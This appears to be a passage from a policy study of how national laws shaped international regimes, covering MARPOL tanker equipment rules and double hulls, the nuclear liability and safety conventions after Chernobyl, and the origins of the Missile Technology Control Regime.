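The requirement would also cost little, because it covered only tankers of more than 70,000 tons built in 1980 or later, and owners had just ordered a great many ships that would be exempt. France and Japan, which had shipbuilding industries to protect, still opposed it, as did Denmark, Germany, Greece, Norway and Sweden, where independent tanker owners were influential. The conference adopted the requirement by thirty votes to seven but rejected double bottoms.

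The oil companies' change of position is better evidence for the effect of domestic law than DuPont's. DuPont hoped to sell a substitute for CFCs, whereas segregated ballast added about $1,500 to the cost of each voyage and earned the owner nothing. The companies supported an international rule before any American rule applied to them, so the threat of American regulation alone seems to have been enough to change their position.

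### The *Argo Merchant* and the 1978 conference

Few governments ratified the new convention. The United States had not done so either, but the Coast Guard copied the convention's tanker standards into American regulations, first for the domestic seagoing fleet in October 1975 and then, on 13 December 1976, for foreign tankers calling at American ports. The Coast Guard added one requirement of its own, effective January 1976, that new tankers over 70,000 tons have some of their ballast tanks positioned to shield the cargo in a collision or grounding.

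Two days after the December extension, the Liberian tanker *Argo Merchant* ran aground southeast of Nantucket Island because of a navigational error. It broke up and spilled about 27,000 tons of heating oil. Several more foreign tankers had accidents near the American coast that winter. The 1973 standards would have done little about ships like these, because about 80 per cent of the tankers that called at American ports were smaller than 70,000 tons.

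In March 1977, President Carter's *Oil Pollution of the Oceans Message to the Congress* (1977) announced much broader rules for American and foreign tankers over 20,000 tons. New tankers would need double bottoms, and all tankers would need segregated ballast within five years. The Coast Guard would board every foreign tanker at least once a year and could turn away ships that failed inspection. Carter also called for an international conference and promised to allow alternatives that gave the same protection.

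The Coast Guard published draft regulations in May but put off the final ones until after the conference. Meanwhile, American delegations explained the plan in Paris, Oslo, Moscow, Tokyo and several other capitals. They told foreign officials and oil companies that anyone who disliked the proposals would have to offer a concrete alternative that protected the sea at least as well.

The industry's alternative was crude oil washing, in which the crew sprays the tanks with the cargo itself during unloading, so most of the oil on the walls goes ashore with the rest. Most owners much preferred this to fitting segregated ballast to old ships, which would have reduced each ship's cargo capacity by about 15 per cent. Greece, Norway and Sweden now favoured segregated ballast on old ships because they had many idle tankers, and a cut in capacity across all fleets would bring them back into use.

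The conference met in February 1978 and compromised. Existing tankers needed either segregated ballast or crude oil washing by 1985, and large tankers built after 1982 needed both. The resulting protocol also required builders to place ballast tanks protectively, according to the Maritime Foundation's *Clean seas*. American regulations had included that requirement for two years, and it is the clearest sign that domestic wording or design entered the treaty. But governments again declined to require double bottoms.

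Congress passed the *Port and Tanker Safety Act of 1978* that October, eight months after the conference. The act required segregated ballast and crude oil washing under American law, so here the international standard came before the statute. The 1978 protocol absorbed the 1973 convention, and the two entered into force together in October 1983.

### Why owners obeyed the equipment rules

MARPOL now contained discharge limits for crews and equipment rules for owners. The discharge limits were cheaper to meet, and governments had adopted them unanimously. One analyst predicted in 1978 that almost no owners would comply with the equipment rules because of the cost of segregated ballast. Instead, owners complied with the equipment rules more than crews complied with the discharge limits, and Mitchell set out to explain why. National power and interests could not easily account for the difference,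 because both sets of rules covered the same countries and ships over the same years.

Mitchell used a shipping register to check the equipment on large tankers in service at the end of 1991. Of those built before 1980, 94 per cent had segregated ballast or crude oil washing as required. Among newer ships, compliance was 98 per cent. Compliance with the discharge limits was much lower. In oil company surveys from 1972 to 1977, just before the fifteen-thousandth limit took legal effect, the companies' own tankers discharged about three times as much as the limit would allow, and independent tankers about thirty times as much. The National Academy of Sciences later assumed that half the world's tankers were breaking the limit in 1981 and 15–20 per cent in 1989. It did not measure these rates, but representatives of the independent owners admitted that tankers often broke the limits, and studies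 of oil slicks and dead seabirds also suggested this.

Breaking an equipment rule was hard to hide because the shipyard, the insurer and the classification society (a private body that certifies ships as sound) all had to know how a tanker was built. An owner who left out the equipment could not get a certificate, and without one could not get insurance. An owner could also break the equipment rule only once per ship, whereas a tanker that made ten trips a year could break the discharge limit 300 times over a thirty-year life.

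The penalties differed just as much. Under the discharge rules, a country that spotted a violation on the high seas had to send the evidence to the flag state, the country where the ship was registered. Flag states earned registration fees and had little reason to prosecute. They imposed fines in fewer than 15 per cent of the cases other countries referred to them, and average fines never exceeded $7,000. Under the equipment rules, any country whose port the ship visited (a port state) could detain it until it complied. Detention cost an owner several thousand dollars a day, and new equipment could cost millions.

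Economics explains part of the result. Owners of older tankers who had a choice installed crude oil washing far more often than segregated ballast, because it saved oil. But nearly every owner who was required to install segregated ballast did so, even though it saved nothing.

The American threat to act alone helped to produce MARPOL, but acting alone would probably have achieved much less. Mitchell notes that the United States took less than 20 per cent of the world's oil imports and registered less than 7 per cent of the world's tankers. Owners would probably have equipped only enough ships to serve American ports. American officials also did not detain ships for equipment violations until MARPOL took effect in 1983. Mitchell argues that detaining foreign ships under a purely American standard would have infringed the rights of flag states.

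### Double hulls after the *Exxon Valdez*

In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded in August 1990 with the Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls on tankers in American waters and set a timetable for withdrawing single-hull ships. Two months before the act, the Oil & Gas Journal's *API Conference Highlights Tanker Designs, Spill Plans* (1990) reported that independent tanker owners had told their trade association, Intertanko, that double hulls were their least preferred way to reduce spills.

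In 1992 governments added a similar requirement to MARPOL, with one regulation for new tankers and another for existing ones. The National Research Council (1998), part of the American National Academies, compared the American and MARPOL rules in a review for the Coast Guard.

| | Oil Pollution Act | MARPOL as amended in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| New tankers | Double hull | Double hull or equivalent, for tankers over 5,000 tons ordered after July 1993 |
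| Alternative designs | Possible in principle, but the government had approved none by 1998 | Acceptable if equivalent |
| Existing single-hull tankers | Out of American ports by 2010, or 2015 for some designs | Retirement after 25 or 30 years, so the last would go by 2023 |
| Main exception | Ships could unload offshore until 2015 | Some ships could sail for five more years by changing how they loaded cargo |

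A National Research Council study of 17 tanker designs found that none was best in every accident, although the double hull was among the best value, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. Congress had chosen the double hull before that study appeared, while other governments wanted to leave room for better designs.

MARPOL also accepted hydrostatically balanced loading, in which the crew limits the oil in a cargo tank so that its pressure on the bottom does not exceed that of the sea outside. If the bottom tears, water tends to enter rather than oil to escape. An owner could use this method to keep a single-hull tanker in service from its 25th to its 30th year. The American law did not recognise the method, but the largest tankers could use it to stay in international trade and then unload offshore under the American exception. The National Academies committee concluded that this virtually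 cancelled the American age limit for them.

The American law had wide reach because it applied to tankers calling at American ports. More than 90 per cent of those tankers flew foreign flags, and about 40 per cent of the world's larger tankers called there each year. A new single-hull tanker ordered in 1991 would have had a limited future in one of the biggest oil markets, and so a lower resale value. Once some owners had paid for double hulls, they had reason to want rivals on other routes to bear the same cost, and flag states had reason to prefer one design standard to several. Unlike the ozone treaty's trade rules, which put pressure on countries that stayed out, the port rule applied to each ship regardless of its government's position.

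Other importing countries had a further reason to agree to a worldwide retirement age for single-hull tankers. The American law kept these ships out of American ports without forcing anyone to scrap them, so without a worldwide limit the oldest could have moved to routes elsewhere. This motive is inferred from the incentives, but Japan and Korea were already taking steps to discourage old tankers from visiting their ports.

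The committee estimated that replacing about 3,000 single-hull tankers with double-hull ones and running them for twenty years would cost $30 billion more than doing the same with new single-hull ships. This was only about ten cents a barrel, or 0.5 to 1 per cent of the delivered price of oil. Owners could expect to pass on much of this cost if every competitor faced it too.

### What double hulls did to spills

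Oil spills from vessels in American waters fell between 1991 and 1995, but the new double hulls explain almost none of the decline. The first compulsory retirements came only in 1995, and double-hull ships made up 10 per cent of the world fleet in 1994. The committee gave more weight to better inspections and to the Act's liability provisions, which made owners more aware of what a spill could cost them.

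Later accidents provide better evidence. *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) studied individual pollution incidents that the Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008. It used tobit regression, a method for outcomes, such as spill volume, that cannot fall below zero. On average, double hulls reduced the size of a spill by 62 per cent in tanker accidents and 20 per cent in tank barge accidents.

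The smaller figure matters a great deal for the United States, because barges caused about half of all vessel spillage there between 1991 and 1995 and tankers only about a tenth. The double-hull ships in the study were also generally newer, so the study would overstate the benefit of double hulls if its regression missed any advantage from being newer or better maintained.

Engineering calculations support the general finding but show that design details matter. The 1998 committee modelled collisions and groundings and concluded that a well-designed double hull greatly reduces the expected loss of oil. However, in its model, tankers whose cargo tanks ran the full width of the ship lost about twice as much oil on average as those with a dividing wall along their length. Some could also become unstable while loading. More than half of double-hull tankers under 160,000 tons had this arrangement,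 which complied fully with the rules. The committee criticised the United States for requiring double hulls without leading the work on technical standards for them. IMO was already drafting rules on stability and oil loss.

### Did the spills or the law change the treaty?

One objection is that governments were reacting to oil spills and would have tightened MARPOL without any American law. The law and the treaty changes could have had a common cause. IMO's *MARPOL Conferences* page says that governments adopted the 1978 protocol in response to the tanker accidents of 1976–77, and a historical note in the U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping* gives the same accidents as the reason for the 1978 American statute.

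The objection is weakest for 1973. Congress had set its deadline in 1972, and the main new equipment rule dealt with routine ballast discharges, which tanker accidents gave no particular reason to regulate. After the *Torrey Canyon* spilled about three times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez* later did, the 1969 agreement tightened discharge limits but required no equipment. Growing environmental concern contributed to the change by 1973, but according to Mitchell's account of the oil companies and shipping states, the American threat also directly influenced the vote.

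Both the accidents and the American threat of stricter rules shaped the outcome in 1978. The United States had already extended its rules to foreign tankers when the *Argo Merchant* ran aground, but Carter proposed much stricter ones in response to that winter's accidents. The conference met to discuss his proposals, and it adopted crude oil washing because this was the industry's alternative to them. There would probably have been no conference in 1978 without the accidents, and a conference held without the American proposals might have had little reason to require anything of existing ships.

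The case for American influence on the double-hull rule rests more on the rule's timing and content than on negotiators' records. Governments refused to require double bottoms in 1973 and 1978, when the United States had only threatened to require them, but accepted double hulls within two years of an American law requiring them. The *Exxon Valdez* spill could also have changed opinion abroad. But governments reacting to the spill alone would have been less likely to choose the design that independent owners liked least, when experts could not call any one design the best.

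After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999, several European governments used the same kind of pressure to push IMO to retire single-hull ships sooner. According to Maritime Reporter (2000), Intertanko then proposed a worldwide phase-out between 2010 and 2015, broadly in line with the American Act's timetable. Ten years earlier, its members had ranked double hulls last. They may have been trying to avoid a faster phase-out, but they chose to defend the American dates.

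In 2001, IMO brought forward its phase-out of single-hull tankers. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, the European Union acted without waiting for further talks. In 2003 it banned single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports and sped up its own phase-out. That December, IMO moved the final date for most single-hull tankers to 2010, with possible extensions to 2015, the same two dates Congress had chosen in 1990.

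## National nuclear regulators, Chernobyl and the nuclear safety conventions

Unlike an oil tanker, which officials in foreign ports can inspect and turn away, a nuclear power station stays in the country that licensed it. For about thirty years governments treated this as a reason to leave reactor safety to each country, and turned down proposals for binding worldwide rules. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, they adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents, and in 1994 a third on the safety of power stations. The 1994 treaty requires each country to have roughly the kind of regulator that the United States and Britain had set up long before.

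### The first regulators

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors if they held a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that its plant will be safe before building it and again before operating it. Inspectors then check that the plant complies with its licence, and the regulator can suspend or revoke the licence if it doesn't.

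The Commission was also supposed to promote nuclear power, which conflicted with its job of deciding whether each reactor was safe. Congress ended this conflict in 1974 by abolishing the Commission and giving licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new agency opened in January 1975 and has no role in promoting the industry.

In October 1957 a British reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for weapons caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. The government stopped the sale of milk from those farms. Two years after the fire, Parliament required commercial reactors to have a licence, but the law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran Windscale. A Nuclear Installations Inspectorate began work in 1960.

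The Soviet Union opened its first nuclear power station in 1954 but did not create a separate state committee to supervise nuclear safety until 1983. The committee had little time to establish itself before Chernobyl, and it had to oversee powerful ministries that were under orders to produce electricity.

### How liability law spread

Liability was the first part of national nuclear law to be written into treaties. In the 1950s American insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, and manufacturers did not want to risk bankruptcy over the rest. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957 to limit that risk. The Act required operators of large reactors to buy all the private insurance available, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two.

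The Act protected companies that supplied reactors in the United States, but not those that sold them to Europe, where a court might hold an American manufacturer liable for a faulty part. Suppliers therefore wanted similar protection abroad, and Western European states, which wanted the reactors, adopted the Paris Convention on nuclear liability in 1960. The Vienna Convention of 1963, negotiated under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), offered much the same system to countries worldwide.

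| | Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Paris Convention, 1960 | Vienna Convention, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Anyone a court finds liable, but the operator's insurance and the government pay | The operator alone | The operator alone |
| Does the victim have to prove fault? | Depends on the law of each American state | No | No |
| Limit for one accident | $560 million | About $15 million, though a state could choose another figure of at least $5 million | Each state could set a limit of at least $5 million |

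The treaties kept the American combination of compulsory cover and limited liability, but the amounts were far smaller because European governments did not at first promise public money on the American scale. A supplementary treaty of 1963 raised the total under the Paris system to about $120 million, partly from public funds. The treaties also made the operator the only party that victims could sue, whereas the American law left other companies legally liable but covered the damages they owed. Both systems protected suppliers financially, but victims in Europe had a simpler case to bring.

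Price-Anderson was probably an important template, but not the only one. Britain, West Germany and Switzerland all passed nuclear liability laws in 1959, while the Paris negotiations were under way. The United States joined neither treaty, largely because making the operator solely liable would have overridden its states' liability laws. When governments drafted a further compensation treaty in 1997, they included a clause that let the United States keep its own system.

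American companies wanted this law abroad because it protected them at home, a different motive from industry's in the ozone and tanker cases. A domestic rule that limits what companies owe can spread more easily than one that adds to their costs, and governments don't need an accident to persuade them to adopt it.

In 1986 the Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention on nuclear liability, and it paid no compensation to other countries after Chernobyl. Two years later governments adopted a protocol linking the two treaties. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) describes this and other treaty changes.

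### Why reactor safety stayed national

The IAEA, which opened in 1957, is best known for checking that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and some proposals for governing AI take it as a model. Its founders also expected it to have power over safety. Fischer explains in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the agency's statute let it impose safety measures on any project it supplied and send inspectors to check them. The founders assumed that most countries would get their nuclear materials through the agency, which would make its safety standards binding across much of the world.

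Countries bought from each other instead, so these powers applied to very little. The agency never formally appointed a safety inspector. In 1976 its Board of Governors, a group of member states, replaced the idea of routine safety inspections with advisory visits that required the host country's agreement.

The agency began a large programme of reactor safety codes in 1974, when countries were ordering 25 to 35 new nuclear plants a year and many of the buyers had never had a plant before. The Board made the codes recommendations, and it rejected binding rules again in the 1980s. Some Western European experts had resisted the programme. According to Fischer, a few suspected it was a disguised attempt to hold back the French and German nuclear industries by imposing American standards. He considers the suspicion unfounded, but it shows that a country's domestic rules can be less useful as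 an international model if other countries see it as a commercial rival.

In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, three IAEA lawyers, Johan Rautenbach, Wolfram Tonhauser and Anthony Wetherall, give a simpler reason for the lack of treaties. Binding rules had long existed for ships and aircraft, which cross borders, but a power station stays within one country's jurisdiction. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain repeatedly told the Board that national authorities were ultimately responsible for safety. Commercial secrecy was another obstacle. The agency had trouble setting up a worldwide system for reporting incidents because a bad record could embarrass a plant's operator or the company that designed it.

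Regulated companies also exerted little pressure. Electricity companies sold most of their power at home, so they had few foreign customers to lose if their regulator was strict. An American utility with an expensive safety system did not compete with Soviet utilities, whereas a tanker owner who paid for a double hull had to compete with owners who hadn't. Reactor manufacturers did compete internationally, but they could build to whatever standard the buyer's regulator required.

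The voluntary codes had some influence. In 1987, 47 countries answered an IAEA questionnaire about their regulators, and their answers generally matched what the codes recommended. But governments were describing their own regulators, and the Soviet case shows that a regulator's existence may reveal little about its work.

### Three Mile Island and the guidelines of 1984–85

On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The reactor building contained nearly all the radiation and nobody was physically injured, but public confidence in nuclear power fell sharply. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share reports of incidents at their plants, and several countries moved safety regulation from their national nuclear energy agency to an independent body.

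Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, proposed two treaties, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents promptly and the other organising help for a country that had one. The Board turned both down. In Fischer's account, its members thought clear guidelines would be enough. According to the three IAEA lawyers, however, governments saw the value of a binding agreement but expected the negotiations to be slow, and they wanted to start with advisory guidelines that might later serve as a basis for a treaty.

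An expert group met in 1982. The IAEA published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984, and guidelines on which events countries should report and what information they should exchange in 1985. Both sets were non-binding, and the Soviet Union ignored the 1985 guidelines after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

### Chernobyl

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power essential equipment until the emergency generators started. To keep the reactor running at low power, they withdrew most of its control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the reaction, and switched off some safety systems. Power surged to an estimated hundred times its normal level, and explosions tore the reactor open.

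The operators broke their own rules, but the regulator and the designers had failed earlier. When the operators tried to stop the power surge by lowering the control rods back in, a fault in the rods' design probably made the surge worse. Engineers had found this fault at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania in 1983. Accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and at another Chernobyl reactor in 1982 had also revealed design weaknesses, and the Soviet authorities had done little or nothing about them. The reactor also lacked a containment, the steel and concrete shell that had held in the radiation at Three Mile Island. Berthold Moser, an Austrian lawyer writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, points out that West Germany, France and Switzerland took such a shell for granted.

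Twenty-eight people died of acute radiation sickness within three months, and the authorities evacuated about 116,000 people from the area that year. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April, two days after the explosion, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station, and that evening the government admitted there had been an accident.

Governments then moved quickly. On 21 May the IAEA's Board called for experts to draft two treaties, on the same subjects Eklund had proposed seven years earlier. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August. The agency's member states adopted them at a special conference in late September. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered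 into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion, and the Convention on Assistance followed in February 1987.

The 1984 and 1985 guidelines help to explain this speed, because they already covered what a country should report and how it should arrange foreign help, which gave the experts a starting point. The draft assistance convention's preamble mentions the IAEA's work on the 1984 guidelines, so its drafters knew of them, although this does not show how much of the wording they used. Moser also traces both treaties to agreements between neighbouring European countries. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had signed an emergency assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963.

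The treaties were also easy to accept because they did not require any country to rebuild or close a reactor. Each treaty needed only three countries to consent before it entered into force, whereas the later convention on reactor safety needed 22, including 17 with a working reactor.

The notification convention covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, and that may affect another country. The country responsible must immediately report what happened, when and, if appropriate, the exact location. It must then provide information others need to protect themselves, such as the likely cause, the amount of material released and the weather that may carry it. But the duty applies only when the release could be of "radiological safety significance" to another country, a phrase the convention does not define. A government that wants to keep quiet therefore has some room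 to argue that it need not report.

Under the convention, reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional. Moser calls this a regrettable omission, and India complained about it when signing. But the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promised to report all their nuclear accidents, including military ones. A country can also refuse to let a court or arbitrator settle disputes about the convention. Even so, the convention turned prompt warning from a recommendation into a legal duty. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page lists 136 parties.

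### From accident reports to reactor safety

A treaty on how countries run their reactors took another eight years. The IAEA revised its codes in 1988 but left them as recommendations. At a conference in September 1991, Klaus Töpfer, the German environment minister, called for a binding convention on nuclear safety. Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund, supported the idea, and experts began work the following year.

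Some governments wanted the treaty to cover every stage of the nuclear industry, including waste. After long discussions, the negotiators limited it to civilian power stations on land and left waste to a separate convention, adopted in 1997. They also decided not to refer to the IAEA's detailed codes, because they worried that technical standards would change many times over the life of the treaty and that writing them into it would fix them in place.

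The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) therefore deals mainly with institutions and procedures. Article 7 requires each country to have safety rules, ban plants from operating without a licence, inspect plants and enforce the terms of their licences. Article 8 requires each country to give a regulator enough authority, money and competent staff, and to effectively separate the regulator's functions from those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

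The convention's technical articles are much looser. A plant's design must provide several reliable layers of protection against a release of radioactive material, but the convention does not specify how many or how strong they must be. Workers' exposure to radiation must stay within limits that each country sets for itself. Governments must plan to shut down an old plant that they cannot bring up to standard, but they may consider the country's energy needs and the economic effects of closing it.

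The convention also has no penalties. If two countries disagree about what it means, they must consult each other at a meeting of the parties. The drafters coined the term "incentive convention" for it because they hoped that countries would comply out of a shared interest in safety.

Articles 7 and 8 closely resemble the arrangements that the leading nuclear countries already had. The United States separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1974, an obvious precedent for the convention's requirement to keep the two functions separate, although the convention does not require two agencies. National rules influenced the treaty through the IAEA. In its early years the agency compared the rules of the main nuclear countries and drew up recommendations from what they had in common. Its later safety principles built on this work, and the IAEA says the convention's duties are based largely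 on principles it published in 1993. This is better evidence of influence than the resemblance alone, but it points to the shared practice of several countries rather than to any one law.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety entered into force in October 1996. Six months later, neither Ukraine nor the United States, whose regulator was among the oldest, had ratified it.

### Peer review

Every three years each country submits a report on how it carries out the convention. The American report, *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), comes from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and INPO, the operators' own institute. Countries read each other's reports, send written questions, and then discuss the answers in groups at a meeting in Vienna. The discussions are confidential, which may let regulators speak more frankly but prevents outsiders from judging whether anyone asked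 hard questions.

The IAEA lawyers argued in 2006 that the reviews had proved the early pessimists wrong. The first meeting, in 1999, gave a general picture of what each country was doing. The second focused on progress since then and drew about three times as many delegates. Delegates at the 2005 meeting concluded that every country present was complying with the convention.

Japan's experience casts doubt on that conclusion. Japan was a party to the convention, but its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, a conflict of interest that Article 8 was supposed to prevent. Japan set up an independent regulator only in 2012, the year after an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima Daiichi. Peer review may have helped other countries improve, but in Japan, which had more than fifty reactors, it did not correct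 one of the clearest problems it was meant to find.

Other pressure had more effect on the oldest Soviet-designed plants. The European Union made the closure of certain reactors in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia a condition of membership, and all of them had shut by the end of 2009. Like the American port rules for tankers, this condition withheld something valuable from those who did not comply. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no comparable incentive. The IAEA and the EU also gave practical help, such as training staff and advising Slovakia and Ukraine on how to set up a regulator.

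### Switzerland's attempt to add a design rule

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the convention's article on design. Its text, given in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) on the conference that considered it, would require new plants to avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination" in an accident. Owners of existing plants would have to apply the same objective when looking for improvements. The proposal left the engineering to each country but set a result that regulators could require of a plant.

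Two-thirds of the parties voting in 2014 agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. The United States and Russia opposed it, and eight European and American diplomats who attended the talks described their resistance in a report carried by Swissinfo. The United States generated more nuclear power than any other country and so had many old reactors to improve, while Russia was the largest exporter of reactors. American and Russian officials worked together to oppose the proposal even though the war in Ukraine had badly damaged relations between their governments.

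Opponents also argued that an amendment would get stuck in national parliaments for years (The Japan Times, 2015). Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the conference, warned against ending up with two sets of rules, since an amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it. These procedural concerns were reasonable, but they would apply to almost any attempt to strengthen a treaty, and the costs probably mattered more.

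At its one-day meeting on 9 February 2015, the conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus instead of voting on the amendment. The declaration contains a similar objective for new plants, but countries are to follow it "as appropriate". For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". Countries must explain in their national reports how they apply these principles, so the declaration changed the peer review without creating a new treaty duty.

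Hans Wanner, the head of Switzerland's nuclear regulator, ENSI, gave two different verdicts on the outcome. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved because the big producers would not support it. In ENSI's own announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the result a success for Switzerland and the world. The first verdict better reflects what Switzerland had asked for.

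In July 2014, seven months before the Vienna conference, the EU adopted a binding directive that requires new plants to be designed to avoid early and large releases of radiation. The Vienna Declaration, which is not binding, also refers to avoiding early releases and large ones. European regulators had been using such terms for several years, so regional rules plausibly supplied the wording of the international text.

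### The 2026 review

The most recent review meeting was in April 2026. By then the convention had 98 parties, of which 37 had nuclear power stations in operation, under construction or permanently shut. Iran, whose Bushehr plant began supplying electricity in 2011, is not a party.

According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), countries sent each other 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered. This suggests that many regulators take the process seriously. But eleven parties stayed away and thirteen submitted no report. None of these countries has a nuclear power station, so this does little direct harm to safety. It is more worrying that Bangladesh, which was building its first station, answered none of its written questions, and that China submitted its report late.

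The reviewers identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions, but the groups of countries doing the reviews used different methods and reached different results. The parties had introduced a list of checks to make the groups more consistent, but it had not solved the problem. A country's assessment may therefore depend partly on which group it belongs to.

Ukraine reported that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of its Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022. The UK government said in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that Russia's presence was preventing the Ukrainian authorities from regulating the plant. Some governments disputed how the plant should appear in the reports. The convention makes each country responsible for the plants under its jurisdiction, which works poorly when another country's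 army controls one of them.

New kinds of reactor may also fall outside the treaty, since it covers only power stations on land. France, Japan and Canada proposed discussing which types the treaty should cover, according to *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a report by the French regulator ASNR. The parties agreed to consider how to take this up before their next review, in April 2029.

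### What the accident did that national law had not

After Three Mile Island, the head of the IAEA proposed treaties on notification and assistance. The United States and Western Europe already had experienced regulators, but governments chose guidelines instead of treaties. They accepted the same two treaties in 1986, although national nuclear law had changed little in between. The main difference was that radiation from Chernobyl had crossed borders, and people in countries without reactors were asking whether their milk was safe.

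The Soviet government's change of attitude also mattered. Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international system of nuclear safety within weeks of the accident, and at a review meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts spoke openly about most of the reactor's faults. A more secretive leadership might have resisted any duty to report accidents. Gorbachev was already loosening controls on information, so Chernobyl was not the only cause of the change, but it gave the government a strong reason to show that it could be trusted.

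The Fukushima accident, the worst since Chernobyl, led many countries to test and strengthen their own nuclear plants. It did not persuade the largest nuclear powers to accept a binding objective that might have required expensive work on old reactors. By contrast, the 1986 treaties had placed very little burden on governments, and the 1994 convention mostly required established nuclear countries to keep the regulators they already had.

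National law contributed more to the 1994 convention than to the treaties of 1986. Domestic licensing law could not supply a duty to warn neighbouring countries, and the drafters of the 1986 treaties had better models in the IAEA guidelines and regional agreements. The experience of national regulators gave the drafters of the 1994 convention a tested list of what a regulator needs, and the regulators' staff write and question the reports on which peer review depends. Without these regulators, governments frightened by Chernobyl might still have promised to keep their reactors safe, but they would have known far less about what to put in the treaty and had few people able to judge whether anyone was keeping the promise.

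## National missile export controls and the Missile Technology Control Regime

An export control does much less good on its own than a strict nuclear regulator, which protects people living near its country's reactors even if other countries' regulators are lax. If the United States stops an American company from selling Libya a rocket motor and a West German company sells one instead, Libya still gets its motor and the American company loses the sale. President Reagan accepted this risk in 1982, when he tightened American controls on missile technology and ordered officials to seek other suppliers' cooperation. Less than five years later, the G7 countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany) announced common rules. They did not sign a treaty, and no disaster had prompted them to act.

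### How an export control works

An export control is a national law that requires a licence to send listed goods or knowledge abroad. A company that wants to export a listed item tells the government who the buyer is and what the item is for. Officials check this against intelligence, and may ask the buyer's government to promise not to put the item in a weapon or pass it on. They grant or refuse the licence. Exporting without one is a crime, punishable in the United States by up to twenty years in prison. Governments now control exports of advanced AI chips in the same way.

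Most countries list munitions separately from dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Dual-use goods are harder to control because an instrument that guides an airliner may also guide a missile. In the United States, the State Department licenses munitions and the Commerce Department licenses most dual-use goods.

Western governments had coordinated their export control lists since 1949 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which worked without a treaty. Its members were Japan, most of NATO and, later, Australia. They aimed to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc, and any member could block another's request for an exception. COCOM was not designed to stop sales to countries such as Argentina or Iraq.

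In 1972 the United States banned exports of space launch technology but offered to launch other countries' satellites at cost, according to Ozga's *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (1994). In 1980 the government's arms control agency warned that foreigners could still buy missile technology piece by piece through ordinary commercial licences. Meanwhile, South Korea tested a ballistic missile, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy, and India launched a satellite on its own rocket.

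Reagan's directive *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (The White House, 1982) prohibited exports that would contribute to another country's strategic missile programme. It covered any missile that a buyer could reasonably modify to carry a nuclear warhead beyond the battlefield, even if the buyer called the project a civilian space rocket. The president could exempt allies such as Britain. Officials reviewing an application had to consider whether the buyer could get the item elsewhere, and had to approach the other possible suppliers.

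In its 1972 tanker law, Congress had also told officials to seek international standards, but there it threatened to exclude foreign ships from American ports. The missile directive mainly restricted American exporters. Foreign companies stood to gain if the United States acted alone, so American diplomats had to persuade those companies' governments that the spread of missiles threatened them too.

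### Why seven governments chose a common policy over a treaty

The United States first approached Britain, and all seven governments met for the first time in June 1983. Two Americans who worked on the project, one in the Pentagon and one in the State Department, wrote accounts of it. Richard Speier started the Pentagon's non-proliferation office in 1982 and helped to negotiate the agreement. His case study of the talks, *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), has a foreword by former State Department official Vann Van Diepen, who warns that the study reflects a dislike of that department. *MTCR* (2018), by the State Department participant, mistakenly places the agreement after Reagan left office, so it is a better guide to the early arguments than to dates.

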